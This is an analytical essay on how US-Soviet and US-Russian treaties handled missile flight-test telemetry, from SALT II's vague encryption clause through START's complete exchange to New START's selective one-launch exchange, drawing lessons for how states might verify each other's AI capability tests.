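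Washington might have listed physical quantities, such as acceleration and fuel flow, instead of channels. Any missile engineer knows that these help to reveal weight, so the list would have disclosed less about American antennas. It would still have suggested which quantities the United States could not measure by other means. Padding the list with data that Washington did not need would have hidden this better but given Moscow more reason to reject it.

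Refusing also had a drawback, because Soviet officials could say that they did not know what they were supposed to change. In a separate dispute over air defense missiles, they similarly told the Americans that they could not respond in substance because they did not know precisely what the concern was based on. In both cases the United States made an accusation but withheld information the Soviets needed to answer it.

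Moscow's question may not have been sincere. If Beecher's sources were right, the Soviet government had turned down a written understanding in October 1978 on which data each side could scramble. By 1985 it was asking for something similar, and the Americans were refusing. Soviet officials could also have begun by offering a list of channels they were prepared to leave readable, which would have revealed nothing about American intelligence. The American paper gives no sign that they did.

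The American delegation had two proposals of its own. One was that the Soviet Union stop encrypting telemetry entirely, which was more than SALT II required, since the treaty expressly permitted some encryption. The other was that it return to its encryption practice of June 1979. The delegation planned to say that American experts had carefully evaluated that practice when they judged whether the United States could monitor the missiles covered by the treaty. As with Vance's examples, the United States would not have to name any channels.

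Returning to the encryption level of June 1979 was probably the best offer a government could make if it wanted to keep its needs secret. But the treaty neither froze encryption at that level nor described that level. The missiles in dispute were also new. The SS-25 first flew in 1983, so the two sides would have had to decide which of its channels corresponded to those of older missiles, some of which burned a different kind of fuel. The CIA document includes a complaint that Moscow had been able to use its interpretation of SALT II to "change the rules in the middle of the game", and acknowledges that this was a major shortcoming of the treaty.

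### Why the clause failed

Ralph Earle, who led the American delegation at the end of the SALT II talks, thought the Soviet Union increased its encryption because the United States had made clear that it would not ratify the treaty, though he called this view subjective. The timing and the Soviet commissioner's remark about having no strict obligations both fit his explanation.

The Soviet Union tested missiles with encrypted telemetry in July and December 1978, before SALT II was signed, and again while the treaty was before the Senate. Ratification would have removed the argument that SALT II was not binding. But Moscow could still have said that its encryption did not impede verification, and the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC) would still have been unable to decide the matter.

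Some evidence suggests that goodwill could make up for vague rules. Robinson reported that the United States had complained in the SCC about encryption under SALT I, the 1972 agreement, and that the Soviet Union then stopped until the tests of 1978. The pause may have been only partial, since the Washington Post's account had some encryption continuing from the mid-1970s. Still, the Soviet Union apparently changed its behavior under looser rules than SALT II's, at a time when both governments wanted the talks to succeed. By the mid-1980s they had much less reason to accommodate each other.

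Yet the same commission could still produce results when a rule was specific. Another dispute concerned Soviet air defense equipment that operated at the same time as equipment for shooting down ballistic missiles. American intelligence divided this activity into three categories, and in June 1985 the two sides signed an understanding that limited the first. By late September, according to the CIA document, the United States had seen no further cases in that category but was still seeing cases in the other two. Moscow seems to have complied with exactly what it had signed, even though relations were poor that year and the argument over encryption was making no progress. However, this evidence covers only a few months, and the dispute arose under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which, unlike SALT II, was in force.

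The wording is therefore the main reason the two sides could never settle the dispute. Non-ratification and bad relations better explain why encryption grew from some channels to nearly all of them. The negotiators had understandable reasons for the vague wording. Moscow had refused a written list, Washington believed Moscow would also refuse a total ban, and American intelligence had strong reasons not to say what it needed. Both governments could sign a ban on encryption that "impedes" verification because each could keep its own interpretation of the word.

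Any rule that forbids concealment only when it matters is likely to run into the same difficulty. Judging whether it matters requires knowing both what the hidden data contains and what the other side can already learn from its own sources. Each government knows only one of these and has good reason to keep it secret. START later avoided the question by prohibiting nearly all encryption of telemetry, whether or not it impeded verification.

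Two states might agree to limit their AI systems' ability to break into computer networks, and promise not to hide test results when doing so would impede verification. One of them might then withhold the results of a software repair test, arguing that the agreement does not limit software repair. The other might object that a system that can find faults to fix could also find faults to exploit. It would then have to say which results it needed, which could reveal the abilities it could not measure itself. The first state could hand over those results and withhold any others that looked worse. The clause would also be harder to enforce than SALT II's. American listeners could hear an encrypted signal and knew that the Soviet Union was hiding something, but a state can test an AI system on its own computers without giving any sign of it.

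## START's exchange of complete flight-test records

START's negotiators removed the word "impedes" from the rules on telemetry. Under Article X, each party had to broadcast all the telemetry from every flight test of an ICBM or SLBM, and could not engage in "any activity that denies full access" to it. NTI's *START I Treaty*, a copy of the text hosted by the US nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, lists encryption, jamming, narrow-beam broadcasting, and encapsulation (storing data on board instead of broadcasting it) as examples of banned activities. The ban on encapsulation covered the "tape bucket" that had worried American officials in 1979.

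Under START, a state alleging a violation had to show only that the other side had hidden test data. It no longer had to show that the data mattered for verification. The state that ran the test also had to hand over its recordings and explain how to read them. The rule had exceptions, but the negotiators defined them by missile type, phase of flight and number of tests a year.

### From launch to complaint

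Suppose Russia launches an SS-18 on March 1. Russian stations record the telemetry the missile broadcasts, and so do any American ships, aircraft and ground stations within range. Under the 1991 deadlines, Russia has 50 days, until April 20, to deliver tapes of all the telemetry through diplomatic channels. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information* explains that if several stations recorded the same signal, Russia can merge their recordings and remove duplicates, as long as it leaves nothing out.

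Each tape comes with a summary giving the type of missile, the date, the kind of recorder and its speed, and details of each track. In the summary, Russia must also list, with clock times, every period of the flight for which it has no recording or a poor one, and explain the cause if it can. If American receivers picked up a strong signal during one of those periods, American analysts can ask why the Russian stations did not.

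If the tapes are incomplete or too poor to process, the United States has 45 days to notify Russia, until June 4 in this example. Russia then has 30 days, until July 4, to send new copies or explain the problem. The cause may be innocent, since copying or shipping can damage a tape. If the United States is still dissatisfied, it can take the matter to the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission (JCIC), START's counterpart to the consultative commission of SALT II.

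The parties later revised the *Protocol on Telemetric Information* to allow 65 days for delivery and 45 for the reply, but they did not change what counted as a reply. A party that said it had lost some of the data could still meet the deadline by sending an explanation, so the procedure could reveal that a recording was missing without any means of recovering it.

### What the numbers meant

A tape holds a stream of bits, and the receiver needs a description of how the tester arranged them. In an invented example, each word has 10 bits, each frame has 100 words, and the missile sends 50 frames a second. A receiver who knows this and the pattern that marks the start of a frame can pick out word 17 in each frame and might read the number 600. To interpret it, the receiver also has to know that word 17 holds the acceleration of the final stage in units of 0.1 m/s², so 600 means 60 m/s².

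START called this description interpretive data and divided it into two parts. The first was the format, which the tester had to supply for everything the missile broadcast except signals from the reentry vehicles. It covered the length of words and frames, the position of every measurement, the order of the bits, how the missile's equipment represented negative numbers, and any compression or error correction. With the format, the receiver could extract every measurement as a series of numbers.

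The second part was the names of the measurements and the factors for converting them into physical units. The tester had to provide these only for data needed to determine the acceleration of the stages and of the platform that released the reentry vehicles, when they separated, and when the missile commanded and made each release. Every other measurement needed only a designator, which did not have to be a name, so a temperature could be labeled "element 43".

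These quantities matched what the treaty limited. Under START, a new type of missile counted as carrying at least the largest number of reentry vehicles it had released in a flight test, and a rehearsed release counted as a real one. The treaty also limited the combined throw-weight of each side's deployed missiles to 3,600 metric tons. Fuel flow, which an American official in 1979 had called important for estimating weight, was not on the list, but START offered other ways to learn about weight. Each side had to exhibit a missile of every type so that inspectors could compare its technical characteristics with the declared ones, and one JCIC agreement covered procedures for weighing missiles.

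The list could be short because it determined only which measurements were labeled. In the SALT II dispute, the United States had refused to name the channels it needed, partly because the Soviet Union could then have encrypted all the others. Under START, each side also received the unlabeled measurements. Analysts could use any they were able to identify, and neither government had to reveal which ones its analysts understood. An AI test would need its own interpretive data, describing the tasks, settings and scoring.

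Article X also prohibited a tester from sending data about the stages or the platform through a reentry vehicle's transmitter. Without that rule, the tester could have moved the most useful measurements to the one part of the missile whose signals came with no description.

### The acceleration profile

Along with the tapes, the tester had to supply the missile's acceleration profile, calculated from all relevant measurements, including any made from outside the missile. The profile gave the acceleration along three axes at least five times a second, to a precision better than 0.1 m/s² where possible. The US State Department's *Provision of Tapes and Data Associated with the Analysis of Telemetric Information*, an annex to the protocol, required the profile to continue for at least ten seconds after the last release, unless the missile stopped responding to control signals first.

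That precision was more than enough for estimating weight. In the earlier invented example, a stage's acceleration rose from 20 to 60 m/s² and 1,500 kg remained at burnout. An error of 0.1 m/s² in each acceleration figure would change the estimate of the remaining mass by about 15 kg, while a 10 percent error in the propellant's mass would change it by about 150 kg.

A precise profile could also expose a trick that concerned the negotiators. A builder might test a missile with extra weight and drop that weight just before the final stage's engine shut down, to learn how the missile flew with a heavier load without having that load counted. It could later replace the weight with warheads. *START I -- Article by Article Legal Analysis* explains that the treaty therefore counted anything that separated from the final stage once the stage was within 1,000 meters per second of its final speed.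 If the stage in the example dropped 100 kg just before burnout, its acceleration would jump from 60 to about 64 m/s², a change more than forty times the required precision.

But the tester decided what to measure. Article X required some on-board measurements without specifying which, and the American commentary explicitly states that this freedom extended to the measurements needed for the acceleration profile. If a flight produced no relevant measurements, which the commentary describes as unlikely, the tester still had to provide a profile based on its engineers' estimates.

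START could stop a government from hiding what it had measured in a flight test, but it relied on the government's own need for data to ensure that it measured anything useful. It probably did, because a builder that removed a missile's accelerometers would deprive its own engineers of the data. This protection is weaker for an old and reliable missile, whose builder may already know how it accelerates.

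### Machines, training and samples

The tester could choose how to record its telemetry, so the other side might receive tapes it had no machine to play. To prevent this, each side had to demonstrate its tapes and playback equipment within 120 days of signing the treaty. If it later changed either, it had to give another demonstration at least 30 days before the first flight that used the new equipment. If only the recording format changed, a written description 60 days before the flight was enough.

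Each side also had to supply sample interpretive data and a sample acceleration profile within the same 120 days. The United States could draw its samples from the Peacekeeper, the Minuteman III or two versions of the Trident, and the Soviet Union from the SS-18, SS-24, SS-25 or SS-N-23. The negotiators limited the choice to modern missiles so that the samples would resemble the data the other side would later have to interpret. These duties applied provisionally from the day of signature, long before the treaty took effect. Both governments said they would voluntarily stop encrypting and jamming telemetry from their flight tests after 120 days.

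The protocol at first required only that each side give the other an opportunity to acquire its playback equipment, and did not require the equipment to be free. The two governments then agreed to supply and install the first machines at their own expense. The *Protocol on Telemetric Information* lists these machines and their model numbers. Russia provided magnetic tape recorders and a unit for converting their signals. The United States provided a tape recorder and a time-code reader, and "as a matter of goodwill" added a telemetry receiver, filters and demodulators. It also supplied a Panasonic video cassette recorder and an RCA color monitor, which it had demonstrated in Washington in August 1992.

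The country supplying the equipment had to provide technical manuals, which could be in its own language, and its technicians had to confirm that the equipment worked before they left. It also had to arrange training, maintenance and spare parts if the receiving country asked and paid for them. The receiving country could not pass the equipment to a third country.

A much shorter rule that required only the delivery of tapes would have let a government comply by sending recordings the other side could not play. The samples and demonstrations also let engineers find such problems before the first real tape was due, while neither government could yet accuse the other of a violation.

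### What each side could still hide

As an exception, START allowed the tester to record reentry vehicle measurements on board during the radio blackout of reentry. If the tester recovered the recording, it had to hand that over too. The American Minuteman II had a wider exemption because its designers had built it to record reentry vehicle data throughout the flight, and changing such an old missile would have been difficult and expensive.

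START allowed a party to encrypt telemetry only during flights of "former" and retired types, and during no more than two flights a year of one existing type. The treaty listed two former types, the Minuteman I and the Polaris A-3, both American. A party that wanted to encrypt flights of an existing type had to name the type at least 30 days before the first such flight. It could not switch to another type until it had retired that one, so it could not move the exemption to whichever missile it was improving. New types did not qualify, so neither side could encrypt flights of a missile it was developing.

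Even on these flights, the tester could encrypt only data about the front section, which carries the reentry vehicles, and only after it or its parts had separated from the rest of the missile. Data about the stages and the releasing platform had to stay readable. This probably satisfied both sides' main concerns. By the time of separation, the receiver had the data it needed on throw-weight and releases. The remaining data mostly described how the reentry vehicle behaved on its way down, including its accuracy, which Soviet negotiators had wanted to keep private in the 1970s and which START did not limit.

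Each side could use encapsulation or encryption on no more than eleven flights a year, and a flight that used both counted as two. No more than four of the eleven could involve any one missile type that had flown with a releasing platform.

Even under these exceptions, a party had to hand over any recording it possessed. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* quotes a 1991 State Department summary that describes the exchange as covering "every test flight". When a flight used encryption, the receiver got tapes it could only partly read. The parties later agreed that the summary of an encrypted recording could omit the track numbers and encoding methods. The receiver could still see when the readable signal stopped and check that this happened after separation.

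Under the US State Department's *Releasability of Telemetric Information*, another annex, a government could publish its own telemetry but not the other side's. It could show the tapes only to people who needed them to carry out the treaty. By contrast, START allowed both governments to publish most of the data they exchanged about the size of their forces as of September 1990. Unlike a count of launchers, a complete flight record could help a third country's engineers a good deal in building a missile.

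### Comparing a tape with the intercepted signal

The government that made the tapes could have altered them, but the requirement to broadcast telemetry openly let the receiver check them against whatever it had recorded itself. If the two recordings showed different values for the same second of flight, the receiver would have grounds for a complaint.

During the reentry blackout, there was no signal to intercept. If a vehicle stored data during this period, the tester had to broadcast that vehicle's measurements before and after the blackout when possible, and transmit some of the stored measurements once the radio worked again. According to the American commentary, these broadcasts would help the other side verify that the tape was authentic. However, the tester did not have to install a transmitter just for this, and some vehicles would hit the ground before the blackout ended.

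A country that altered a tape could not be sure which parts of the flight the other side had intercepted. American secrecy about its listening stations therefore helped to deter Russian cheating under START, although it had made it harder to agree on a rule during the SALT II dispute. An American ship, for example, might have recorded the same seconds of flight that Russia changed. Russian engineers could still guess that the early part of a flight, deep inside their own territory, was the hardest to intercept. Because the United States had the least data of its own on that part, the tapes were most useful there but also hardest to check.

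A match between the recordings would show only that the tape was a true copy of the broadcast. The tester could have broadcast false measurements or supplied a false conversion factor. If the tester in the invented example made every acceleration look 2 m/s² lower than it was, the analyst would see a rise from 18 to 58 m/s² and calculate that 1,350 kg remained at burnout. The true figure was 1,500 kg, so the false data would hide 150 kg of load.

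The false figures would also imply the wrong speed. If the stage burned for a minute, they would add up to 120 meters per second less than the missile had gained. A missile that much slower would land hundreds of kilometers short, and American radar could see where it actually came down. Multiplying every acceleration by the same false factor would also give the wrong speed, without changing the estimate of the load, which depends only on the ratio between the accelerations.

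A forger had to make the false data match an entire flight that the other side was watching by several methods. Most of this protection against forgery came from the missile's visible motion. Temperatures and pressures inside the missile had much less effect on anything an outsider could see, so false values would have been harder to catch.

### The exchange from 1994 to 2009

After the Soviet Union dissolved, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine took its place in the JCIC alongside the United States. The commission could change the technical details of the telemetry rules without a formal treaty amendment, as long as it did not change the parties' substantive rights or obligations. According to the US State Department's *Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission Agreement Number 1*, each agreement needed the consent of all five governments. A government that had not signed usually counted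 as consenting if it did not respond within 30 days of receiving the text.

The US Department of Defense lists 55 JCIC agreements, and nine of them changed or added to the telemetry rules:

| JCIC agreement | What it did for the telemetry exchange |
|---|---|
| 6 | Committed each side to supply playback machines |
| 10 | Added machines that Russia had demonstrated in January 1993 |
| 11 | Allowed copies of tapes and references to interpretive data already supplied |
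| 17 | Prohibited public release of the other side's data |
| 18 | Set procedures for training, maintenance and spare parts |
| 26 | Shortened the summary for encrypted recordings |
| 35 | Extended the delivery deadline from 50 to 65 days |
| 41 | Extended the deadline for answering a complaint from 30 to 45 days |
| 48 | Set procedures for machines demonstrated after START took effect |

Most of these agreements were about machines, paperwork and deadlines. The two extensions suggest that at least one side found the original schedule hard to meet. None of the nine agreements reopened the question of which telemetry a party had to share. SALT II's commission also needed agreement from every government, but it had to deal with a word that each side read differently, which is much harder than agreeing on 15 more days.

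The list does not show how often tapes arrived late or incomplete. The governments exchanged complaints and replies with each other, and the tapes were confidential, so if one government accuses the other of withholding data, outsiders cannot check the recording to see who is right.

Even a perfect exchange would have left some disagreements, because telemetry could show when an engine stopped and when a reentry vehicle left, but the governments still had to agree on which of START's two throw-weight formulas applied. The stricter formula, for missiles whose final stage released the reentry vehicles itself, also counted the weight of that stage and its remaining fuel. American negotiators believed they had written it for one missile, the Soviet SS-N-23, but late in the talks the Soviet Union declared that it had no missiles of that design. Two days before the signing, the United States accepted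 the more lenient formula for the SS-N-23 but reserved the right to object in the JCIC if a new or modified missile used a similar design.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation judged that START's telemetry had helped the United States monitor Russian missile development and had "ensured" that Moscow did not try to add warheads to existing types of missile. The first claim is plausible because American analysts received complete recordings of flights whose signals they had previously picked up only in part. The word "ensured" is too strong, because telemetry could reveal a test with extra reentry vehicles, but only an inspector could find extra ones on a missile in its silo. START provided separate inspections for that purpose.

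During the New START negotiations, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation wrote that American intelligence agencies would probably prefer to keep the exchange. It also thought that if the exchange ended, the United States could make up for much of the lost information in other ways.

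## New START's exchange of a few selected tests

New START kept much of START's procedure for exchanging telemetry. But it covered at most five test flights a year from each side, where START had covered nearly all of them, and each government chose which of its own flights to include.

### Why the duty shrank

START assigned each missile type a number of warheads, and every deployed missile of that type counted as carrying that many, even if it carried fewer. The number was meant to reflect what the type could do, which flight tests helped to show. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, the US commentary on the treaty, explains that New START instead counted the reentry vehicles actually mounted on each deployed missile. Each bomber counted as one warhead, and the total could not exceed 1,550.

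Inspectors could check how many warheads a deployed missile carried, which telemetry could not show. The host government declared the number on each deployed missile at a base, and the visiting team chose one missile to inspect. According to the State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), inspectors could check up to ten missiles a year this way.

New START also dropped START's limit on throw-weight and let each side develop new types of missile. The Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation cited this as one reason the treaty did not need telemetry. With no restriction on new types, neither government had to work out a missile's launch-weight or throw-weight to tell whether it was new, so the dispute over the SS-25 could not have arisen.

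New START repeated a phrase from SALT II, prohibiting concealment that "impedes" verification by national technical means. This time the word was unlikely to cause a dispute about telemetry, because none of the treaty's limits depended on telemetry and it expressly allowed each side to hide the signals from most of its tests.

### Russia's objections

Russia wanted a smaller exchange. In the talks of 2009 and 2010, it complained that it was testing new missiles while the United States was mostly flying old ones. The Minuteman III had entered service in 1970 and the Trident II in 1990. American engineers could therefore learn from a Russian recording how a missile still in development was performing, while Russian engineers would learn much less that was new from an American recording.

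Russia also complained that the exchange did not cover the interceptors the United States was testing for missile defense. American engineers could use Russian telemetry to improve defenses against Russian missiles, but Russia would get no data on the interceptors.

The complaint about new missiles correctly described who would learn more, although Russia had accepted the same imbalance under START while it tested the Topol-M. Whether the complaint about interceptors was fair depends on which part of a flight the recordings cover. American interceptors based in Alaska and California are designed to hit a warhead after the missile's engines have burned out, so their designers would learn more from data on reentry vehicles and decoys than from data on how the stages accelerate.

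New START met the first complaint by letting each side choose which flights to share data from, so Russia could leave out its new missiles. It partly met the second by excluding all data from reentry vehicles. But interceptors stayed outside the treaty, as they had under START. In the preamble, the two sides acknowledged a link between offensive and defensive weapons, and the new consultative commission could discuss the features that distinguish interceptors from ICBMs. Neither provision gave Russia any telemetry from an interceptor test.

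Disputes over missile defense and trust had also stopped a planned US-Russian Joint Data Exchange Center, according to Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026), a report on launch notifications.

### How a year's exchange worked

In a hypothetical example, Russia test-flies eight missiles in 2012, five of an old type and three of a new one. It must notify the United States before each launch. For any flight whose telemetry it might later share, it must also state the broadcast frequencies, to the nearest tenth of a megahertz, and the modulation method. These rules come from the treaty's Annex on Telemetric Information, published by the Department of Defense.

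Russia names two flights of the old missile as candidates and must broadcast their telemetry without encryption or jamming. For the other six flights, it can deny access by any method.

Stating the frequencies helped the other side record the signal and later check any tape it received against its own copy, but it did not commit the tester to hand over a tape. In this example, American receivers can collect unencrypted signals from two flights even if Russia provides a recording of only one.

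Early the next year, the two governments met in the Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC), New START's successor to the JCIC, to agree on how many flights to exchange. Under Part Seven of the treaty's protocol, the number had to be the same for both sides and no higher than five, but the protocol set no minimum.

Each government then chose the flights it would share. The other side could ask for a particular flight during the discussion but could not insist on it. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* describes this choice as the testing party's "ultimate right". A government could choose a flight it had encrypted, and the commission would then discuss how to exchange the data.

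Both sides had to deliver their recordings simultaneously, within 60 days of the commission's decision, so neither could collect the other's data and then withhold its own. The decision on flights in 2012 came on February 19, 2013, which made the deadline April 20. A recording of a flight on March 1, 2012, could arrive nearly fourteen months after the launch, compared with 50 days under START's original rules. The delay might not matter much if the exchange was meant to reassure, but an analyst following a missile in development could receive the data after the builder had changed the design.

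If the description of the data was inadequate, the receiver had 180 days to object and the tester had 60 days to reply. As under START, the tester could reply with an explanation instead of better data.

### What the recordings covered

The two governments settled the remaining details in Geneva on February 7, 2012. The Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Agreement Number 1 On Procedures for Conducting Demonstrations of Recording Media* (2012) set out how each side would show the other that its recordings could be played. Agreement Number 2, signed the same day, defined which part of a flight the recordings would cover.

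Each recording began when the first stage ignited. It normally ended with the command that separated the final stage from the platform that releases the reentry vehicles. If the missile went out of control before then, the recording ended one second after the loss of control or when the signal was lost, whichever came first.

The recording therefore stopped before the platform released anything. Unlike START's tapes, it gave the receiver no way to count releases.

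The recordings could still help with throw-weight, because they included the final stage's acceleration at ignition and at burnout. An analyst could use these to estimate the total load, as in the SALT II example, but not the number of warheads.

However, the analyst first had to work out which measurement was acceleration. The tester had to name only the data needed to identify the separation command, and the Annex did not require a separate acceleration profile. An experienced analyst could probably recognize acceleration by its rise during each burn and its sharp drop when the engine stopped. A temperature inside an equipment bay would be much harder to identify.

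New START was stricter than START about format descriptions. The tester had to supply a complete description of the data format with every recording, whereas the parties to START had agreed to allow references to descriptions already supplied. Playback had become simpler. Russia demonstrated a single device, made by a research center at a university in St. Petersburg. The Bilateral Consultative Commission's list of American equipment had one playback device with a keyboard, a mouse and two cables. The receiving government had to pay for any playback equipment it acquired.

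The exchange also covered satellite launches that used a ballistic missile or its first stage, according to the Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation. A government could apparently have met a year's obligation by sharing data from one of these launches, with no weapon test.

### One launch a year

In the Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Decision on the Number of Launches of ICBMs and SLBMs* for 2011, the two sides agreed to exchange data on one launch each. They agreed on the same number in every later decision that is public.

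| Year of the launches | Date of the decision | Launches exchanged by each side |
|---|---|---|
| 2011, from February 5 | February 7, 2012 | 1 |
| 2012 | February 19, 2013 | 1 |
| 2013 | February 28, 2014 | 1 |
| 2014 | February 20, 2015 | 1 |
| 2015 | April 19, 2016 | 1 |
| 2016 | April 11, 2017 | 1 |
| 2017 | April 19, 2018 | 1 |
| 2018 | April 11, 2019 | 1 |
| 2019 to 2021 | No published decision | Not public |
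| 2022 | None; Russia refused to meet | 0 |
| 2023 | None; Russia refused to meet | 0 |

The decisions moved from February to April because in October 2015 the parties extended the deadline for their annual discussion from 65 to 120 days after the start of the year.

A single flight could be a small share of a year's tests. In 2024, the United States test-launched three Minuteman III missiles, so one recording would have covered at most a third of its flights that year. The published decisions do not list the missiles whose data the governments exchanged, so outsiders cannot tell whether Russia ever shared a recording from a new type of missile.

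American critics disliked the arrangement from the beginning. In the week of the first decision, The Daily Signal, a conservative US outlet, said that exchanging data on only one launch set a bad precedent and reduced whatever value the exchange had for transparency. It accused American negotiators of giving in to Russia and of having already downgraded telemetry from a means of verification. Critics also objected that a government could share data from an old missile while hiding tests of a new one, which the Annex permitted.

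The treaty's defenders, including Robert Gates, then the US defense secretary, replied that it did not need telemetry. During the talks, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation had suggested that the United States could get much of the same information in other ways. These arguments addressed whether the United States could check the limits it had negotiated, but the critics wanted to learn about Russia's new missiles whether or not a treaty limited them.

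The Senate approved New START by 71 votes to 26 in December 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022). One of the Senate's conditions required an annual report on whether Russia was complying, how far either side had encrypted its telemetry, and how useful the exchanges had been.

### How the exchange ended

In February 2021 the United States and Russia extended New START for five years, the longest extension the treaty allowed. From 2022, according to the State Department, Russia failed to allow inspections or convene the BCC as the treaty required. On February 28, 2023, Russia formally told the United States that it was suspending the treaty, and it stopped sending treaty notifications the same day. In March the United States proposed an emergency BCC meeting, which Russia promptly refused. The United States also told Russia that the suspension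 had no legal force.

On June 1, 2023, the United States began withholding its own notifications about missiles and launchers and called this a lawful countermeasure. It also said it would stop providing telemetry, but for a different reason. The State Department said in a statement quoted by Inside Defense that the treaty required an exchange only on "an agreed number of launches". Russia had refused to meet to agree on a number, so the department said the United States did not have to provide telemetry "unilaterally".

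The State Department later found that Russia had violated the treaty by refusing to discuss and agree on the number of tests to share for 2023. The finding could not restore the exchange, because it required a new agreement every year and either government could stop it by missing one meeting. START, by contrast, had required each side to deliver the recordings from every flight test without any further agreement.

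New START's suspension also provided some evidence on the argument about telemetry. In its report on 2024, the State Department could not confirm that Russia had stayed within the limit of 1,550 warheads and said it might have exceeded the limit by a small number at times. To explain the uncertainty, the department cited the loss of inspections, twice-yearly declarations and notices of changes in deployment, but not the loss of telemetry. This supports the defenders' claim that the warhead limit did not depend on telemetry. It does not answer the critics' complaint about new missiles, because the treaty did not limit what those missiles could do.

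The treaty expired in February 2026. A simpler agreement from 1988, in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other before launching ballistic missiles, continued after the suspension. Inside Defense reported that the United States was still sending Russia these notifications after it stopped sharing telemetry, and Pacific Forum describes the agreement as a model of how such measures can survive extreme political tension.

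A launch notification reveals little about a missile's performance, and both governments benefit from it immediately. The launching country does not want its rival to mistake a test for an attack, even when relations are bad. A telemetry recording delivered a year later does not prevent that mistake. It also gives away engineering data, which is harder to justify once the other side has stopped cooperating.

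### The proposal for a US-Chinese exchange

The Diplomat's *US-China Need a Missile Launch Notification Deal* (2014) proposed that the United States and China first agree to announce missile launches and then consider sharing telemetry from every test. The notifications would make it easier for each side to study the other's missiles, because it would know when to watch.

A 2025 article in The Diplomat proposed that the United States and China start arms control with telemetry. China has often avoided arms control agreements, pointing out that its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones, and Chinese observers suspect that Washington wants to use limits to reduce China's capabilities. The article argued that telemetry could avoid this objection because the two countries could exchange selected data without limiting any weapons. China says it would use nuclear weapons only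 in retaliation, and the data could show that its missiles were able to retaliate. The article suggested launch notifications as a natural next step.

The absence of limits is an advantage, and under New START two rivals exchanged telemetry without using it to check limits. But according to the article, telemetry would reveal a missile's accuracy as well as its range and performance. An exchange on New START's terms would reveal little about accuracy, because it would exclude data from the reentry vehicles and stop before the platform released them. To demonstrate that its warheads could reach their targets, China would have to share data that the United States and Russia had agreed to withhold.

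China could make the same complaints that Russia made in 2009. It is modernizing its nuclear forces on a large scale, and the Pentagon estimates that it will have 1,000 nuclear weapons by 2030. Its test recordings might therefore reveal more than American ones. American interceptors would again be excluded unless the two governments agreed otherwise.

The earlier proposal probably has the steps in a better order. Washington and Moscow kept notifying each other of launches after the telemetry exchange stopped, and China has accepted a similar arrangement with Russia since 2009. The Washington Examiner's *US and allies demand 24-hour notice for ballistic missile launches* reported that the United States and its allies had called on all countries to give a day's warning, after Washington criticized China for failing to alert others to an ICBM launch.

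*Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (Davenport, 2026) reported that President Trump said he had presented a "denuclearization" proposal to President Xi Jinping during a visit to China in May 2026. Exchanging test data would be a much smaller step, but it would still require China to show a rival how some of its missiles perform.

### What the tester's choice does to the sample

In the earlier example, Russia flew eight missiles in a year, five of an old type and three of a new one. Suppose it did so every year and the two sides drew one flight a year at random for exchange. The chance of drawing only old missiles for eight years would be (5/8)⁸, or about 2 percent, so the United States would almost certainly receive at least one recording of the new missile in that time. If Russia chose the flights, it could share a recording of the old type every year.

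Exchanging data on more flights would not necessarily have helped. If Russia chose the flights, it could meet even the treaty's maximum of five with its five old missiles. If five of the eight flights were drawn at random, the chance of getting only old missiles would be 1 in 56, again about 2 percent, but after a single year. Critics who objected to receiving data on only one launch were therefore focusing on the less important problem, since a higher number would have given the United States more data on missiles it already knew as long as Russia had enough old ones to fly.

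In New START's warhead inspections, the inspectors chose which missile to examine, so a government that had put extra warheads on some of its missiles could not steer them toward the others. If one missile in ten carried extra warheads and the inspectors picked ten at random, they would have about a 65 percent chance of finding at least one. The two governments needed the inspection data to check a limit. They exchanged telemetry only for openness, and they let the tester choose which tests to share.

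A recording chosen by the tester still shows, if genuine, that the missile can do at least what it did on that flight. But it may be a poor guide to the other flights, and the likely direction of the error depends on why the tester chose it. A government that wants to protect a new design will choose an unremarkable flight of an old missile, while one that wants to impress a rival, as China does in the 2025 proposal's scenario, will choose its best flight.

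American analysts also had some protection against being misled by Russia's choice. They could detect launches with satellites and radar, so they knew roughly how many flights Russia had left out. They could also see when Russia encrypted a particular missile's telemetry, which might suggest that the missile was worth watching.

In an AI exchange on New START's terms, each state would choose which systems to report. It might report a model that anyone can already buy access to and leave out a stronger one that a company or government agency uses only internally. Requiring states to name a system before testing it would not help much, because a state could run the evaluation in private and see the score before deciding whether to name the system. The receiving state would also have trouble estimating how many systems the report omitted, since it cannot count another country's AI models by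 satellite. It could ask to choose the systems itself, as New START's inspectors chose missiles, but those inspectors chose from a declared list of the missiles at each base. A state that wanted only some reassurance might accept a self-selected report, but one checking a limit on AI capabilities would first need a reliable list of the other side's systems.

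## What an AI test record would have to contain

If two states agreed which AI systems to report on, tested them, and exchanged only one percentage for each, the results would be nearly impossible to interpret. Such an exchange would be quick and would give away very little. START required a package of recordings, descriptions and equipment, and each item has a rough counterpart in an AI test.

| What START required | AI counterpart | What the reader cannot tell without it |
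|---|---|---|
| Summary with missile type and date | Model version, date and settings | Which system produced the result |
| Tapes of the telemetry | Transcripts of every attempt | What the model did |
| Frame format | Task set and its version | What the tasks demanded |
| Names and conversion factors | Scoring rules, with the instructions given to any grader | What counted as success |
| Acceleration profile | Score calculated from the attempts, with its uncertainty | Whether a gap between two scores means anything |
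| Admitted gaps in the recording | Failed, interrupted and discarded attempts | Whether the score covers the whole test |
| Playback equipment | A harness the reader can run | How much the software around the model contributed |
| Sample data before the first exchange | A trial exchange on an older model | Whether each side can read the other's records |

Some of these pairs match better than others. A transcript is mostly ordinary text, so an analyst can follow much of it without a description of its format, unlike a missile's stream of bits. Playback equipment is less like a test harness, because a tape shows the same flight every time, while a harness runs the model again and usually produces a somewhat different result. The harness also needs a model to run, which the other state may not hand over.

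START required a precise acceleration profile, but the precision of an AI score depends largely on the number of tasks in the test. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government guide, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. On a different set of similar questions, it could plausibly score anywhere from 74 to 89 percent. A second model that scored 87 percent might be no better. Narrowing the margin to one percentage point either way would take about 5,400 questions.

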